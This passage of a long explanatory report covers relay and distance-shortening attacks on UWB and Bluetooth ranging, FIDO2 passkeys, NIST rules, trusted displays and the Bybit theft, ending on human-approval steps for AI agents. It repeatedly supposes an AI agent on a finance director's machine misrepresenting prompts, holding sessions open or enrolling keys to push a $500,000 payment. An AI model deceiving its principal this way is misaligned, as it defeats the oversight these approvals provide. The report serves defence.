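| iPhone and NXP SR040 | 4.80 m | 1.87% |
| iPhone and NXP SR150 | 9.68 m | 2.15% |
| iPhone and Qorvo DWM3000 | 8.13 m | 3.09% |

Leu and colleagues compare the 4% rate, about one in 25, with typical false acceptance rates of one in 2²⁰ (about a million) for gates and one in 2⁴⁸ for mobile payments. The length of the secret sequence would leave a thief with almost no chance only if the thief had to guess it.

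The percentages count every clearly shortened measurement, including those that still put the phone too far away to unlock a car. The attackers could not control how much a measurement was shortened or when, but they could keep trying. If 2% of measurements were short enough to unlock a door, and each were independent of the others, 50 measurements would give a 64% chance of at least one success.

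A car could require several short measurements in a row. At a constant rate of 4%, three in a row would happen by chance about once in 15,600 attempts. But the rate in the iPhone test varied, reaching 7.7% over one stretch of 300 measurements, which would make three in a row about seven times as likely. A car also has less than a second to decide before its owner notices a delay. Apple's software for app developers filtered out readings more than a metre from the median of the last 11, but not when an iPhone measured its distance to another company's device, as it would with a car.

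Leu and colleagues told Apple and NXP about the attack and were still notifying Qorvo when they published it. Their study records no reply from any of the companies. They did not open a car, and they used the manufacturers' publicly available settings, so a carmaker's private configuration might have performed better. Outsiders could not check this because the manufacturers kept their receiver algorithms secret.

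### Repairs to the receiver

IEEE 802.15.4z specifies the format of the messages but not how a receiver should find the first arrival, so a chip can comply with the standard and still accept false peaks. Leu and colleagues suggested that receivers should check the quality of the early match separately, instead of accepting it because a good match follows. They also called for a public algorithm that researchers could examine. Shortening the search window would reduce the largest possible error, but ranging would fail more often when a key is in a pocket.

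*Resilient Random Time-hopping Reply against Distance Attacks in UWB Ranging* (2024) proposes that the replying device wait for a random time, so that an attacker cannot predict when to interfere. In tests on Qorvo chips ten metres apart indoors, with 10,000 attack attempts in each case, the attack success rate fell from 60.67% to zero in the chip's more vulnerable mode and from 0.3% to zero in another. Zero successes in 10,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.03%, so the result shows a large improvement but does not establish the one-in-a-million level expected of a gate.

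*Security Analysis of Time-of-Arrival Estimation via Cross-Correlation under Narrow-Band Conditions* (Anliker, Coppola and colleagues, 2026) lists other progress on UWB. Joo and Choi proposed ways to detect false peaks, and Luo and colleagues showed in 2024 how to secure high-rate receivers. Other researchers have developed methods for testing the security of finished chips. A newer amendment to the standard, IEEE 802.15.4ab, keeps the nanosecond-long pulses. But attackers can also exploit the correction for differences between the two clocks, so a better search for the first arrival does not secure the whole measurement. A buyer also cannot tell from the standard's name alone whether a particular phone or car contains the improved receiver.

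### Bluetooth's own distance measurement

The Bluetooth specification now includes the improved ranging that the Bluetooth SIG mentioned in 2022, under the name Channel Sounding. It has two methods, which devices can use separately or together. One times a message and its reply, much as UWB does. The other sends plain tones at several frequencies and calculates the distance from how much each tone's phase has shifted on arrival.

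The timed method uses channels 1 or 2 MHz wide, compared with about 500 MHz for UWB. On a 1 MHz channel, each symbol (the piece of signal that carries one bit) lasts about a microsecond, in which light travels 300 metres. Averaging many measurements can make the result accurate when nobody is interfering. But a long, smooth symbol is predictable, which an attacker can exploit without knowing the secret bits.

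Anliker and colleagues explain the problem with a standard approximation:

x(t + Δt) ≈ x(t) + Δt × x′(t)

Here x(t) is the strength of the signal now and x′(t) is how fast it is changing. If the signal is at 0.50 and rising by 0.002 per nanosecond, it will be at about 0.60 in 50 nanoseconds. An attacker can make this estimate without knowing the bit that the symbol carries. By continuously reshaping the signal in this way, the attacker can make it appear to the receiver to have arrived earlier. The approximation works only over times that are short compared with the symbol, so an attacker can't use it to advance UWB's nanosecond pulses by a useful amount.

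In simulations of 100 messages for each setting, the attack made messages on a 1 MHz channel seem to arrive about 61 nanoseconds early on average, equivalent to 18 metres. The average on a 2 MHz channel was 17 metres. A physical prototype advanced the 1 MHz signals by about 20 metres, but the researchers tested it by cable with laboratory instruments and did not attack a commercial Bluetooth device over the air. A real attacker would also have to follow Bluetooth's rapid jumps between channels, an engineering problem that Anliker and colleagues did not solve. They argue that channel hopping is a practical obstacle and should not count as long-term protection.

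The errors were consistent, with a standard deviation of less than 3 cm on the 1 MHz channel. Averaging the measurements or discarding outliers would not expose this attack, because every measurement is wrong by almost the same amount. In the Ghost Peak tests, by contrast, most measurements remained correct and a few were far too short.

For secure uses, the Bluetooth specification requires receivers to calculate a score that should reveal tampering, and it suggests three ways to do this. Anliker and colleagues tried all three and found that scores under attack overlapped so much with scores from ordinary noise that any threshold strict enough to catch the attack would also reject many legitimate devices. One of the three has proved useful against a different attack, which the Bluetooth SIG disclosed in November 2025. Attackers could distort the timing by amplifying part of each symbol, and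 the SIG introduced a check that effectively detects the repeated changes in strength.

Adding the tone-based method does not solve the problem. A wave's phase shift repeats every cycle, so a longer path can produce the same reading as a shorter one. Researchers have published separate attacks on this method, and its narrow tones can also be reshaped in the same way as the timed messages. Anliker and colleagues suggest sharper symbols, or joining neighbouring channels into a wider one, but both use more radio spectrum. Wi-Fi's ranging standard, IEEE 802.11az, keeps long symbols but is designed to make their contents unpredictable.

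### Limits and estimates

The published attacks leave each method with a different margin of error.

| Method | What attacks have shown | What a "near" result can support |
|---|---|---|
| Passive car key without ranging | Relays over 60 m of cable, with time limits loose enough for kilometres | The key can exchange messages with the car |
| Bluetooth signal strength and response time | A relay to a phone 25 m away, with at least 80 ms to spare | The phone can exchange messages with the car or lock |
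| Bluetooth Channel Sounding, timed | About 18 m too short in simulation | A rough distance, with tens of metres of doubt if somebody is interfering |
| Bluetooth Channel Sounding, tones | Separate attacks that shorten the distance | A good estimate if nobody is interfering |
| High-rate UWB | Up to 12.45 m too short, in about 2% to 4% of measurements on chips from 2021 | A limit as reliable as the particular receiver |
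| Low-rate UWB | Pulses that the receiver can check individually | The strongest case for a secure limit, if both devices are honest |

Even an imperfect time measurement makes some frauds much harder. An attacker who can shorten a Channel Sounding distance measurement by 18 metres still cannot make a phone in another city appear to be in the room, at least by that method. But 18 metres could be enough to attack a car parked outside a house or a payment terminal in an office above a street.

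Products also differ in what they do with the measurement. An AirTag shows its owner roughly where the keys are, and an occasional wrong reading does little harm. In Leu and colleagues' tests, one false measurement was enough to make an iPhone display a HomePod's music controls. Some cars unlock only if a UWB measurement falls below a threshold, and so far ADAC has not managed to open and drive away such cars with its relay equipment. Autorevue lists BMW, Hyundai, Kia, Mercedes and Suzuki among the makers that, like Volkswagen, now sell some models with better protection. It also reports that for 17 brands, including BYD, Fiat, Honda, Opel and Tesla, ADAC found no protection in any car it tested.

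ADAC's tests are narrower than Ghost Peak's. The club's equipment extends the range of the key's signal, which adds travel time that a UWB system can detect. It does not fake an early arrival, as Ghost Peak did. A pass is good evidence that a car resists the relays thieves are known to use, but not that it resists an attacker who interferes with the measurement itself.

Autorevue reports that ADAC cannot yet say in general how secure phones are as car keys, because independent tests are lacking. Such tests would need to cover both phones and cars. Leu and colleagues found that one vulnerable device shortened the distance that both devices recorded, so a car with a sound UWB receiver could still unlock while the driver is too far away if the driver's phone has a weak one.

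## The touch on a security key, 2014 to 2026

Security keys depend on a deliberate action by the owner, one of the remedies Fernick proposed for Bluetooth relays. People often leave a key plugged into a laptop, where malicious software can request a signature at any time. A distance check would not have solved this problem for the keys' designers.

### From U2F to passkeys

The touch goes back to Universal 2nd Factor (U2F), a standard for logging in with a small device as well as a password. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind U2F, circulated an early draft, *FIDO U2F Raw Message Formats*, in February 2014. The Alliance defined an error code for when a key rejects a request because nobody has touched it yet, and called the touch a "test of user presence".

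In 2018 U2F became part of a larger project, FIDO2, which has two halves. The Client to Authenticator Protocol (CTAP) covers the messages between a computer and a security key, and FIDO Alliance (2018) kept the old U2F messages in it under the name CTAP1. WebAuthn, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), covers the exchange between the browser and the website. FIDO2 keys, which most people know as passkeys, can replace the password altogether and can be stored on phones, laptops or security keys. The current version of WebAuthn, W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), became a full recommendation on August 25, 2026.

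WebAuthn has two separate tests. User presence means that somebody interacted with the device, usually by touching it. User verification means that the device also matched a PIN, a fingerprint or something similar.

### One sign-in, step by step

Suppose the finance director signs in to the company's payment service at pay.example.com with a security key.

1. The service sends the browser a random challenge and the domain that the key belongs to, example.com. W3C's sample code uses 32 random bytes for the challenge. NIST requires at least eight.
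2. The browser checks that the page's own address falls under that domain. It then writes a short record, called the client data, which contains the challenge, the page's origin (https://pay.example.com) and a label marking the request as a sign-in. It sends the key the domain and a hash of this record.
3. The key finds the private key it created for example.com and waits for a touch. If the service requires user verification, the director also has to enter a PIN or use a fingerprint.
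4. The key signs a message and returns the signature.
5. The service checks the signature against the public key on the director's account. It also checks the challenge, the origin, the domain and the user presence flag, and the user verification flag if it required one.

The signature in the fourth step is

s = Sign(private key; SHA-256(domain) ‖ flags ‖ counter ‖ SHA-256(client data))

where SHA-256 is a hash function with a 32-byte output and ‖ joins one string to the next. In the simplest case the four parts take up 32, 1, 4 and 32 bytes, which makes 69 bytes or 552 bits. User presence is one of those bits, and user verification is another.

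The counter normally rises each time the key signs. If the service receives a number no higher than the last one, somebody may be using a copy of the key. W3C calls this "a signal, but not proof", because a faulty key or messages arriving out of order could produce the same result. Some keys always report zero. Yadav and Seamons (2023), in *A Security and Usability Analysis of Local Attacks Against FIDO2*, list this method of detecting copies among four underlying flaws in FIDO2 as services and browsers had implemented it.

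### What a valid signature establishes

If every check passes, the service has strong evidence that the director's private key signed the message after the service issued the challenge, and that the browser reported the right website. It also has the security key's report of a touch, which is as reliable as the security key.

A touch doesn't identify the person, but user verification with a PIN, fingerprint or face narrows down who it could be. NIST allows PINs as short as four characters but requires the device to be disabled after at most ten wrong entries in a row, so a thief has about one chance in 1,000 of guessing a random four-digit PIN. With the six digits that NIST recommends, the chance falls to one in 100,000. NIST also requires that a stranger's fingerprint or face match no more than once in 10,000 attempts. *An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication* (2026) notes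 that biometric data stays on the user's device, so the service never receives it.

W3C cautions that user verification does not give the service "a concrete identification of the user". It indicates that the same user has returned, and people who share a PIN or have each enrolled a finger on the same device count as one user.

W3C's introduction describes a sign-in as proving the "presence and consent" of the person who registered the key, but its glossary defines consent as including reading and understanding the prompts. The single bit that records a touch cannot show that the person did either. An ordinary security key has no screen, so W3C leaves the computer to display the prompts. If the director is working on the agent's machine, the agent can operate the computer that displays what the touch is for.

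The signed message has no field for a payee or an amount. A service can build those details into the challenge so that the signature covers them, but to check them the director would need a trusted display, a screen whose content the agent cannot alter.

### Why a false website fails

Tycoon 2FA's customers could forward a one-time code because the code did not depend on where the victim typed it. Suppose a criminal tries this with the director's key, using a fake page at example-pay.com that passes along the real service's challenge. The browser will not use a key for example.com on a page from another domain. If the fake page instead asks for a key for its own domain, the director's device has none. Even if a faulty browser skipped the check, the client data would contain the fake page's origin, and the real service would reject the signature.

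Origin binding resembles the mutual identification that Bengio and colleagues rejected for identity cards, but the browser, rather than the customer, reads the site's name and puts it into the data that the key signs. Even if the fake page fools the director completely, the criminal doesn't get a usable signature.

This protection depends on the website's address, not on distance. A fake page fails whether the criminal's server is across the street or on another continent, but a browser at the right address will pass wherever the key is. W3C says designers generally assume that a security key is close to the computer, because USB and Bluetooth have a limited range, but the signature contains no measurement of distance. The 2018 version of CTAP requires the computer and the key to authenticate each other and communicate over a confidential channel, but does not specify how to set that channel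 up. W3C also warns that if a device accepts requests from afar, a touch may not protect its owner, because people "can be tricked into authorizing remotely initiated malicious requests".

Origin binding also depends on the browser reporting the true address. The key signs a hash of the client data and cannot check whether the address the browser wrote there is correct. To study what could happen if a criminal took over a browser extension, Yadav and Seamons built malicious extensions and demonstrated attacks on ten popular websites that used FIDO2. They found that many existing extensions already had enough permissions to do the same, but found none doing so. An agent with full control of a browser would have at least as much power as such an extension. On the agent's machine, then, origin binding still defeats an outsider's fake page, but the service has to trust the machine's own software.

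### Signing in on a computer with a phone

People can use a passkey stored on their phone to sign in on a nearby computer. The method, long known as hybrid transport, checks that the phone is near the computer. FIDO Alliance's *Proximity Exchange Protocol* (2026), a working draft dated July 17, describes how it works.

1. The computer displays a QR code containing a public key and a 16-byte secret.
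2. The owner scans the code with the phone, which then broadcasts a short encrypted message over Bluetooth.
3. The computer has to receive and decrypt that broadcast before it can complete the connection.
4. The sign-in messages then travel between the two devices, encrypted, through an internet service or over a local radio link.

According to the draft, the broadcast is necessary because a criminal could otherwise display a QR code on a website and persuade somebody in another country to scan it. With the broadcast, the criminal also needs to control a Bluetooth radio near the victim.

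The computer only has to receive the broadcast, and neither device times it. NIST accepts wireless technologies with a range of up to 240 metres for this purpose, which it chose as the maximum expected range of Bluetooth, so a radio in a neighbouring building could satisfy the check. Khan's relay against the Tesla showed that an attacker can use a Bluetooth signal well beyond its normal range.

Published reviews agree that the remaining weakness is an attacker close to the victim. inovex's *Phishing for Passkeys* concludes that a targeted phishing attack can succeed if the attacker has a device within Bluetooth range while the victim is using the fake page. On the W3C's public mailing list, van Dijk pointed out that this was not new, citing Langley's *A Tour of WebAuthn* (2024), and argued that the designers had given up a little security to make passkeys easier to use. Satragno (2026) wrote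 that nobody had found a way to make the method immune to local attacks, but that security keys have similar problems, since a criminal could persuade somebody to plug a key into the wrong machine. These sources offer engineers' judgements about the design rather than counts of frauds. They suggest that the Bluetooth check is effective against criminals who send mass emails from abroad and much weaker against an attacker who is willing to come near the victim.

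Several people on the same list proposed repairs. Kuckuk suggested that the device holding the passkey should include in its signed response how the request reached it, and later that services should be able to refuse hybrid sign-ins. Kuckuk wanted to keep hybrid sign-in for most purposes, since few people face attackers in person and it is convenient for signing in on a television. However, the device that signs may not receive information about the route. Yubico's *CTAP 2.3* describes hybrid transport as not applicable to security keys, but Kniep (2025) found that an Android phone could accept a hybrid request and then let the owner answer it with a security key. The key receives what looks like an ordinary local request.

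Lal, a contributor to the draft, suggested using a near-field tap to prove proximity, and perhaps UWB ranging once more devices support it. The July draft already lets a tap replace the QR code, although the phone still has to pass the proximity check before it connects. A tap has a far shorter nominal range than Bluetooth, but relay attacks on payment cards have defeated taps too, whereas UWB would at least measure the distance.

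None of these repairs would help much against the agent in the $500,000 example. The agent may be running on the director's own laptop, which has working Bluetooth and is a metre from the director's phone. It can then display a genuine QR code and receive the genuine broadcast. The director's only protection is to understand what the request is for and decline it.

### What NIST requires

NIST's current rules, *Authentication Assurance Levels*, treat a deliberate action and resistance to phishing as separate requirements and set them for three levels of confidence.

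| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication intent | Not required | Recommended | Required |
| Phishing resistance | Not required | Recommended; services must offer it | Required |
| Keys that can leave the device | Permitted | Permitted | Prohibited |
| Time before signing in again | 30 days | 24 hours, or 1 hour idle | 12 hours, or 15 minutes idle |

The times are recommendations, except for the mandatory 12-hour limit at level 3. US federal agencies must also require phishing-resistant sign-ins from their staff and contractors.

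NIST requires the person to show intent separately for each sign-in request, and the authenticator itself must establish that intent. A click on a web page in the agent's browser therefore would not qualify, even if the button were labeled "Approve". Face recognition does not always qualify either, because a phone's front camera may capture the owner's face while they are doing something else.

NIST accepts two methods of phishing resistance. WebAuthn uses verifier name binding, which ties the response to the website's authenticated name. The smartcards that US government employees carry use channel binding, which ties the response to the particular encrypted connection. NIST considers channel binding more secure because it still works if a criminal obtains a certificate in the real website's name.

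The last row of the table matters most for agents. A director who touches a key at nine in the morning can stay signed in at level 3 until nine at night. The idle limit is supposed to end the session when the director stops working, but an agent that keeps clicking in the same browser may keep it open. A service could ask for another sign-in just before each large payment, which would be much better evidence that somebody was there at the time. The signature would still cover only the sign-in, unless the service put the payment into the challenge.

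### Enrolling the wrong key

The main practical objection to security keys is that an attacker may be able to add their own key to an account instead of copying the owner's. The service accepts any key on the account's list, so the attacker can then produce valid signatures with a real touch and a correct PIN. Ghost Tap exploits the same weakness in payments, since criminals start by adding a stolen card to their own phone.

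Someone with a stolen session token of the kind Tycoon 2FA collected could enrol a key if the service lets any logged-in browser do so. An agent in the director's browser could do the same. It might not need a physical key, since W3C allows passkeys that exist entirely in software. W3C also specifies a virtual device for automated testing, for which the test program decides whether the user counts as verified. A service can trust the flags in a signature from software like this only if it trusts the software.

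The latest version of WebAuthn also lets a website create a passkey without a prominent prompt if the user has already consented. The browser may then skip both the touch and user verification, so W3C omits the presence check from the service's enrolment steps for these passkeys. This option makes it easier to move customers away from passwords, but a service that guards large payments has good reason to turn it off.

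NIST's rules for adding a key to an account close part of the gap. According to Temoshok and colleagues, the owner must first sign in at the highest level available on the account or the highest level at which the new key will be used, whichever is lower. If the director already has a level 3 key, nobody can add another with just a password and a code. But if the account has only a password and codes, which reach level 2, a level 2 sign-in is enough. A criminal who has phished the password and a code could enrol the account's first security key before the director does.

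Account recovery presents a similar problem. NIST bans emailed sign-in codes but not emailed recovery codes, which it does not class as authentication, so an agent that answers the director's email could read one. Somebody who gets into the owner's cloud account may also be able to obtain the synchronised passkeys stored there. NIST prohibits such passkeys at level 3 because their private keys must be able to leave the device.

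Attestation is one reply to these objections. When someone registers a security key with an account, the device can supply a statement, signed with a key from its maker, that shows which model created the new private key. The service can then refuse software and unapproved devices. inovex recommends strict limits on which devices people may use to create a passkey, and NIST advises federal agencies to use attestation in their internal systems. Attestation doesn't show who owns the device, however, so a criminal who buys the same model as the director can also supply a genuine attestation.

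Supervised enrolment deals with ownership of the key. In one of W3C's examples, an employer posts a security key that already contains a passkey and sends a temporary PIN by a different route, so a thief who intercepts the parcel still lacks the PIN. A company could also have an administrator hand over the key in person, and refuse any later request to add a key from an ordinary session. That moves some of the risk to the administrator, whose own account then needs at least as much protection as the director's.

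A second key, enrolled at the same time as the first, makes weak recovery methods unnecessary in most cases. If the director loses one key, they can sign in with the other and register a replacement, with no code sent to a mailbox or phone. NIST requires services to provide a way to disable a lost device as soon as somebody reports it. The spare needs its own PIN and a locked drawer, because it can approve payments just as the first key can.

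## Devices that show what is being signed, 2018 to 2025

Once somebody touches a security key, it signs whatever the computer has sent it, so a director who means to approve one payment can unknowingly approve a different one. In *Authentication and Delegation with Smart-Cards* (1993), Abadi, Burrows and colleagues considered a similar problem for people who have to log in through a workstation they may not trust. A card with its own keypad and display would let its owner use it without going through the workstation. For practical reasons, they also designed protocols for simpler cards, whose owners must trust the workstation for part of the exchange.

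British banks later issued handheld readers, with a keypad and a small screen, that used the customer's bank card to compute codes for online banking. Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson examined these readers in *Optimised to Fail* (2009) and concluded that the designers had simplified them too far. The same typed number could mean different things to the bank, and the screen did not make clear which meaning applied. A criminal who controlled the customer's computer could therefore ask for a code under a pretext and use it for something else.

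### A code for one payment

The European Commission's 2018 regulation on strong customer authentication, which has applied since September 14, 2019, requires approval binding for many online payments. The regulation calls this four-part requirement dynamic linking.

1. The payer knows the amount and the payee.
2. The authentication code is specific to that amount and that payee.
3. The bank accepts the code only for the amount and payee to which the payer agreed.
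4. Any change to either one makes the code invalid.

Suppose the finance director's bank is in the EU, and the director approves a $5,000 invoice from a familiar supplier. The director's phone computes

t = MAC(shared key; N, supplier, $5,000)

where N is the bank's nonce. If the agent attaches t to a transfer of $500,000 to a stranger, the bank computes the code for the stranger and $500,000, gets a different value, and refuses. An ordinary one-time code would have passed, because nothing in it depends on the payment.

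The calculation doesn't help if the agent shows the director one payment and sends the phone another, because t will then be correct for the wrong payment. Only the first part of the rule addresses this. The regulation requires banks to protect what the payer sees from tampering, but it doesn't require a separate device, so the payer may start and approve a payment on the same phone.

The rule also has gaps that matter to companies. For a batch of payments, the code must be specific to the total and the list of payees. On a literal reading, an agent could move money from one payee on the list to another without invalidating the code. Banks may also skip these checks for payments that companies make through dedicated corporate systems, which could well include a $500,000 transfer, if the national regulator is satisfied that those systems are secure enough.

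### A prompt that Android could not alter

In October 2018 Google released a feature that gave some phones a trusted display. Danisevskis (2018) described it in *Android Protected Confirmation* as the first such feature in a major mobile operating system. The feature relied on the trusted execution environment, a part of the phone's processor that runs a few small programs separately from Android. An approval took five steps.

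1. The payment app supplied a short text, such as "Pay $500,000 to Northgate Supplies". It could attach other data, including the service's nonce.
2. The trusted environment took over the screen and drew the text itself.
3. The owner accepted by pressing the power button twice, as Nok Nok's *Android Protected Confirmation and FIDO* describes.
4. The phone's protected key store signed the text and the attached data, using a key that worked only for messages confirmed in this way.
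5. The service checked the signature and compared the signed text with the payment it was holding.

The Android Open Source Project's *Android Protected Confirmation* states that a service could rely on the owner's approval even if an attacker had taken over Android or its kernel, the core of the operating system. Malicious software could still request a prompt with the wrong payee, but the owner would see that payee and the signature would cover it. If the software asked the owner to approve a $5,000 payment and then submitted one for $500,000, the service would detect the difference.

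The screen did not show the attached data, so anything the owner needed to judge had to be in the text. Android Developers' *Android Protected Confirmation* also warns app makers that the prompt was not confidential. The two presses, like a touch on a security key, did not identify the person.

At the time of Nok Nok's article, only Google's Pixel 3 supported the feature. Google later deprecated it. The developers' note accompanying the change, reproduced in OmniROM's *Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation*, lists high costs for phone makers and low adoption by app developers as the reasons. Each maker had to write and maintain its own code for drawing on the screen from inside the trusted environment, and no shared version was possible. Few phones offered the feature, so app developers had little reason to support it, which gave phone makers little reason to pay for it.

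The note points developers to keys that work only after the owner has authenticated, for example with a fingerprint, and acknowledges that these are less secure. Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) explain in *I-HITL* that the secure hardware receives confirmation that a fingerprint matched, but no longer of what was on the screen at the time, so the service has to trust Android and the app for that.

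### Wallets with their own screens

Cryptocurrency owners had a stronger reason to pay for a trusted display, because no bank can reverse a transaction once the network has accepted it. A hardware wallet is a small device that holds the owner's private keys and has its own screen and buttons. According to *The Missing AI Layer Is Not Security. It's Authority* (2026), by the wallet maker Foundation, the computer prepares a transaction and the device displays the destination, amount and fee. The device signs only after the owner has read and approved these details. In wallets made by Ledger, a French manufacturer, the chip that holds the keys also drives the screen directly, so that malware on the computer cannot change what appears there.

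This works well for a plain payment. But an Ethereum transaction can also be an instruction to a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain and may control money. The device receives the instruction as code. If it cannot translate the code, it displays the code itself or a short fingerprint of it, and the owner must approve or refuse without being able to read the instruction. The industry calls this blind signing and the readable alternative clear signing. In the talk *DeFi Can’t Move Forward Without Clear Signing*, Guillemet (2024), then Ledger's chief technology officer, described blind signing as the default in decentralised finance and "an existential threat". Guillemet gave the talk in November 2024, three months before the largest cryptocurrency theft on record.

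### Three signatures at Bybit

The Dubai-based cryptocurrency exchange Bybit kept much of its customers' ether (Ethereum's currency) in what it called a cold wallet. A smart contract made by the company Safe released the money only with signatures from three authorised people. According to Dfns, which sells wallet software, each signer logged in to Safe's web page, reviewed the transaction there and connected a Ledger device to sign it.

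Every two or three weeks, Bybit moved ether from the cold wallet to one for daily business. On the night of February 21, 2025, chief executive Ben Zhou and two other executives had to approve such a transfer, according to Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report. Zhou, who was at home in Singapore, signed last. Half an hour later, the chief financial officer phoned to say that all the ether was gone.

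Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* says that the attackers tricked a Safe developer earlier that month and stole session tokens for Safe's Amazon cloud account from the developer's workstation. They used this access to alter the web page that Safe served to its customers. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) reports the interim findings of Sygnia, one of two forensic firms that Bybit hired. The altered code activated only for Bybit's wallet and one other address, which probably belonged to the attackers. Sygnia found the code on every computer used to sign the transaction. Two minutes after the theft, the attackers restored the clean page.

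The page showed each signer the expected transfer but sent a different transaction to the Ledger. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, worked out the difference from the altered code and the public blockchain.

| | What the signers meant to approve | What they signed |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Move ether to another Bybit wallet | Replace the program that controls the cold wallet |
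| Amount | Thousands of ether | Zero |
| Type of operation | 0, an ordinary call | 1, run another contract's code with the wallet's own authority |

CriptoNoticias, a Spanish-language news site, gives the intended amount as about 13,000 ether in one article and 30,000 in another. The loss was larger than either figure because the signed instruction handed over control of the whole wallet. The attackers then emptied it in separate transactions that needed no further signatures from Bybit. CertiK, a blockchain security company, counted 401,346 ether, 113,375 tokens tied to ether's value and 90 units of a dollar-linked coin, worth about $1.46 billion in all. The FBI attributes the theft to North Korea in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025).

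An analyst quoted in *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, in Communications of the ACM, put the amount recovered or frozen at $40 million, less than 3% of the loss. According to the Wilson Center, Zhou said the thieves had converted 86.29% of the stolen ether to bitcoin by March 20. Bybit borrowed from other firms and drew on its reserves to keep paying withdrawals.

Most of the evidence discussed so far would have been valid. The right people signed at that moment, using genuine devices whose private keys nobody had copied. A distance check or a fingerprint check would also have passed. Approval binding failed because the signatures covered an action that none of the signers had accepted.

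Requiring three signers is useful if they make their mistakes independently. If each signer independently had a one-in-ten chance of missing a false transaction, all three would miss it once in a thousand times. But Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) points out that all the signers used the same compromised interface. One altered page deceived them all, so the second and third signatures added far less protection than independent checks would have.

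### What the signers could read

Changpeng Zhao, former chief executive of the rival exchange Binance, asked in comments reported by The Block whether the signers had signed blind or failed to check properly. The evidence suggests they did some of both.

Zhou gave his account in a livestream within hours of the theft. According to CriptoNoticias, he said the Ledger's screen had shown a block of code rather than a clear destination, and that he had checked it, but not in full detail. But according to CertiK's summary of the livestream, he said he did not verify the data on the device before signing. In *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, an investigator from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, also says the signers approved without verifying the full details on their hardware.

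Even a careful signer would have had trouble noticing anything wrong. Rivas and colleagues reconstructed what a wallet might have displayed, using another maker's device for illustration. A wallet that supported a standard called EIP-712 would have listed the transaction's fields by name, but the most important field would still have held a long string of code. The best clue was the operation type, which was 1 instead of the usual 0. A signer would have had to know what the digit meant, and even then it might not have looked suspicious, because Bybit had approved a legitimate transaction of the same type on January 14. The instruction also called a function named "transfer", and the signers expected to be making a transfer.

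On the day of the theft, Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) identified malware on several signers' devices as the likely cause, and compared the case with thefts from WazirX ($230 million, July 2024) and Radiant Capital ($50 million, October 2024). Sygnia's investigation instead traced the altered code to Safe's servers and found no breach of Bybit's systems. This finding is more worrying for anyone who relies on well-protected office computers, because even a laptop free of malware will display a false page sent by a trusted supplier.

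Bybit (2025) said that its own infrastructure was intact and that the attackers had used a Safe developer's credentials to deceive the signers. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation said that the compromised developer's machine had led to "a disguised malicious transaction". According to Ledger Insights' *Bybit crypto hack*, Safe's later investigation with the security firm Mandiant confirmed that the attackers had changed the user interface but not the smart contract. The contract therefore enforced its rule correctly, since the transaction had the three valid signatures it required.

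### Replies after the theft

Safe rebuilt its infrastructure and replaced its credentials. It also appears to have added a check on its server, which Rivas and colleagues tested. The server now rejects a proposed transaction if the signature does not match the details submitted with it. This check would have interrupted the theft, because the altered page attached each signature to the original, harmless details before passing them on. Attackers who control the page could still submit matching details while displaying different ones to the signers.

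A more lasting remedy is to make the device's own screen readable. EIP-712, which predates the theft, names the parts of a message but cannot explain an instruction inside another instruction. Rivas and colleagues call for new standards that can explain these nested instructions. Ledger's engineers had already proposed one, ERC-7730, in 2024. Somebody writes a description file for a contract, and the wallet uses it to turn each instruction into labelled text. The signer then depends on whoever wrote and checked the file, because a false description would produce a readable but false screen.

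Engineers disagree about how much new technology this requires. In *Enforceable Human-Readable Transactions*, a discussion on an Ethereum research forum, one participant objects that Ledger's devices have supported readable messages for years, and that added complexity gives attackers more to exploit. The participant suggests that each signer use a different brand of hardware wallet and that the devices recognise a list of approved contracts. Using different brands would reduce the risk that one faulty device misleads every signer, but it would not make the code on the screens easier to read.

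Rivas and colleagues also suggest giving the signers less to interpret. Bybit needed only to transfer ether and a few other tokens, but its contract accepted arbitrary instructions. A contract limited to transfers could have shown the signers readable messages and could not have replaced its own program. They add that an internal service checking each transaction against fixed rules might have blocked the theft, even with all three signatures.

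Ledger's *Learning From The Bybit/Safe Attack* (2025) recommends a similar combination, in which a central hardware module interprets each request, enforces a list of permitted recipients, and sends the details over an encrypted channel to the approvers' own screens. Ledger sells this system and says it would have made a similar attack impossible. The argument for having secure hardware interpret the request is sound, but Bybit's signers were already using Ledger devices, so buying a trusted display is clearly not enough.

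CertiK advises signers to simulate a transaction first and to check it on a second device. In the Radiant Capital theft, however, CertiK reports that neither a manual review nor a simulation revealed the fraud, because both showed the legitimate transaction while the hardware wallets received the malicious one. Candide's *What Blind Signing Actually Means* describes a later tool, Safe OpenSig, designed to address this problem. It runs the simulation on a phone instead of the computer and shows what the Ledger hardware wallet should display, so the signer can compare the two screens. An agent that controlled both the phone and the computer could falsify the simulation, but not the Ledger's screen.

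A bank transfer would be much easier to display to the finance director than Bybit's transaction, because the payee, account number and amount fit on a small screen. An agent's request to change production software is closer to Bybit's case. The device could show a fingerprint of the new code, and a signature would bind the approval to exactly that code, but the director would not learn what the code does.

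There is still little evidence that people have adopted clear signing. Ledger has announced an integration with 1inch, a service for exchanging cryptocurrencies, that moves confirmation from the computer to the wallet's screen. But this is only one product among many, and the announcement does not show how many transactions people now sign that way.

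## Human approval in products for AI agents, 2025 and 2026

Companies that build approval steps for AI agents mostly reuse existing parts, such as security keys, passkeys, fingerprint readers and face checks. They add rules for deciding which actions need human approval, a way to send the request to the right person, and some link between that person's answer and the action. Most published descriptions come from the companies that sell or run these systems, and few name a customer.

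### A tap on a security key

IBM, Auth0 (which sells login software) and Yubico (which makes the YubiKey, a widely used security key) have designed an approval step for a case much like the $500,000 payment. Kaul, a partner at IBM Consulting, and a co-author at Yubico use the same sum as their example in an article published ahead of a security conference in March 2026. The payment would go through five steps.

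1. An agent on IBM's watsonx platform proposes the transfer.
2. A policy engine compares it with the company's rules. Routine actions go ahead, but this one is above the limit, so the engine holds it.
3. Auth0's software sends the finance director a request through a separate channel, using a standard called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication. The request reads "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X."
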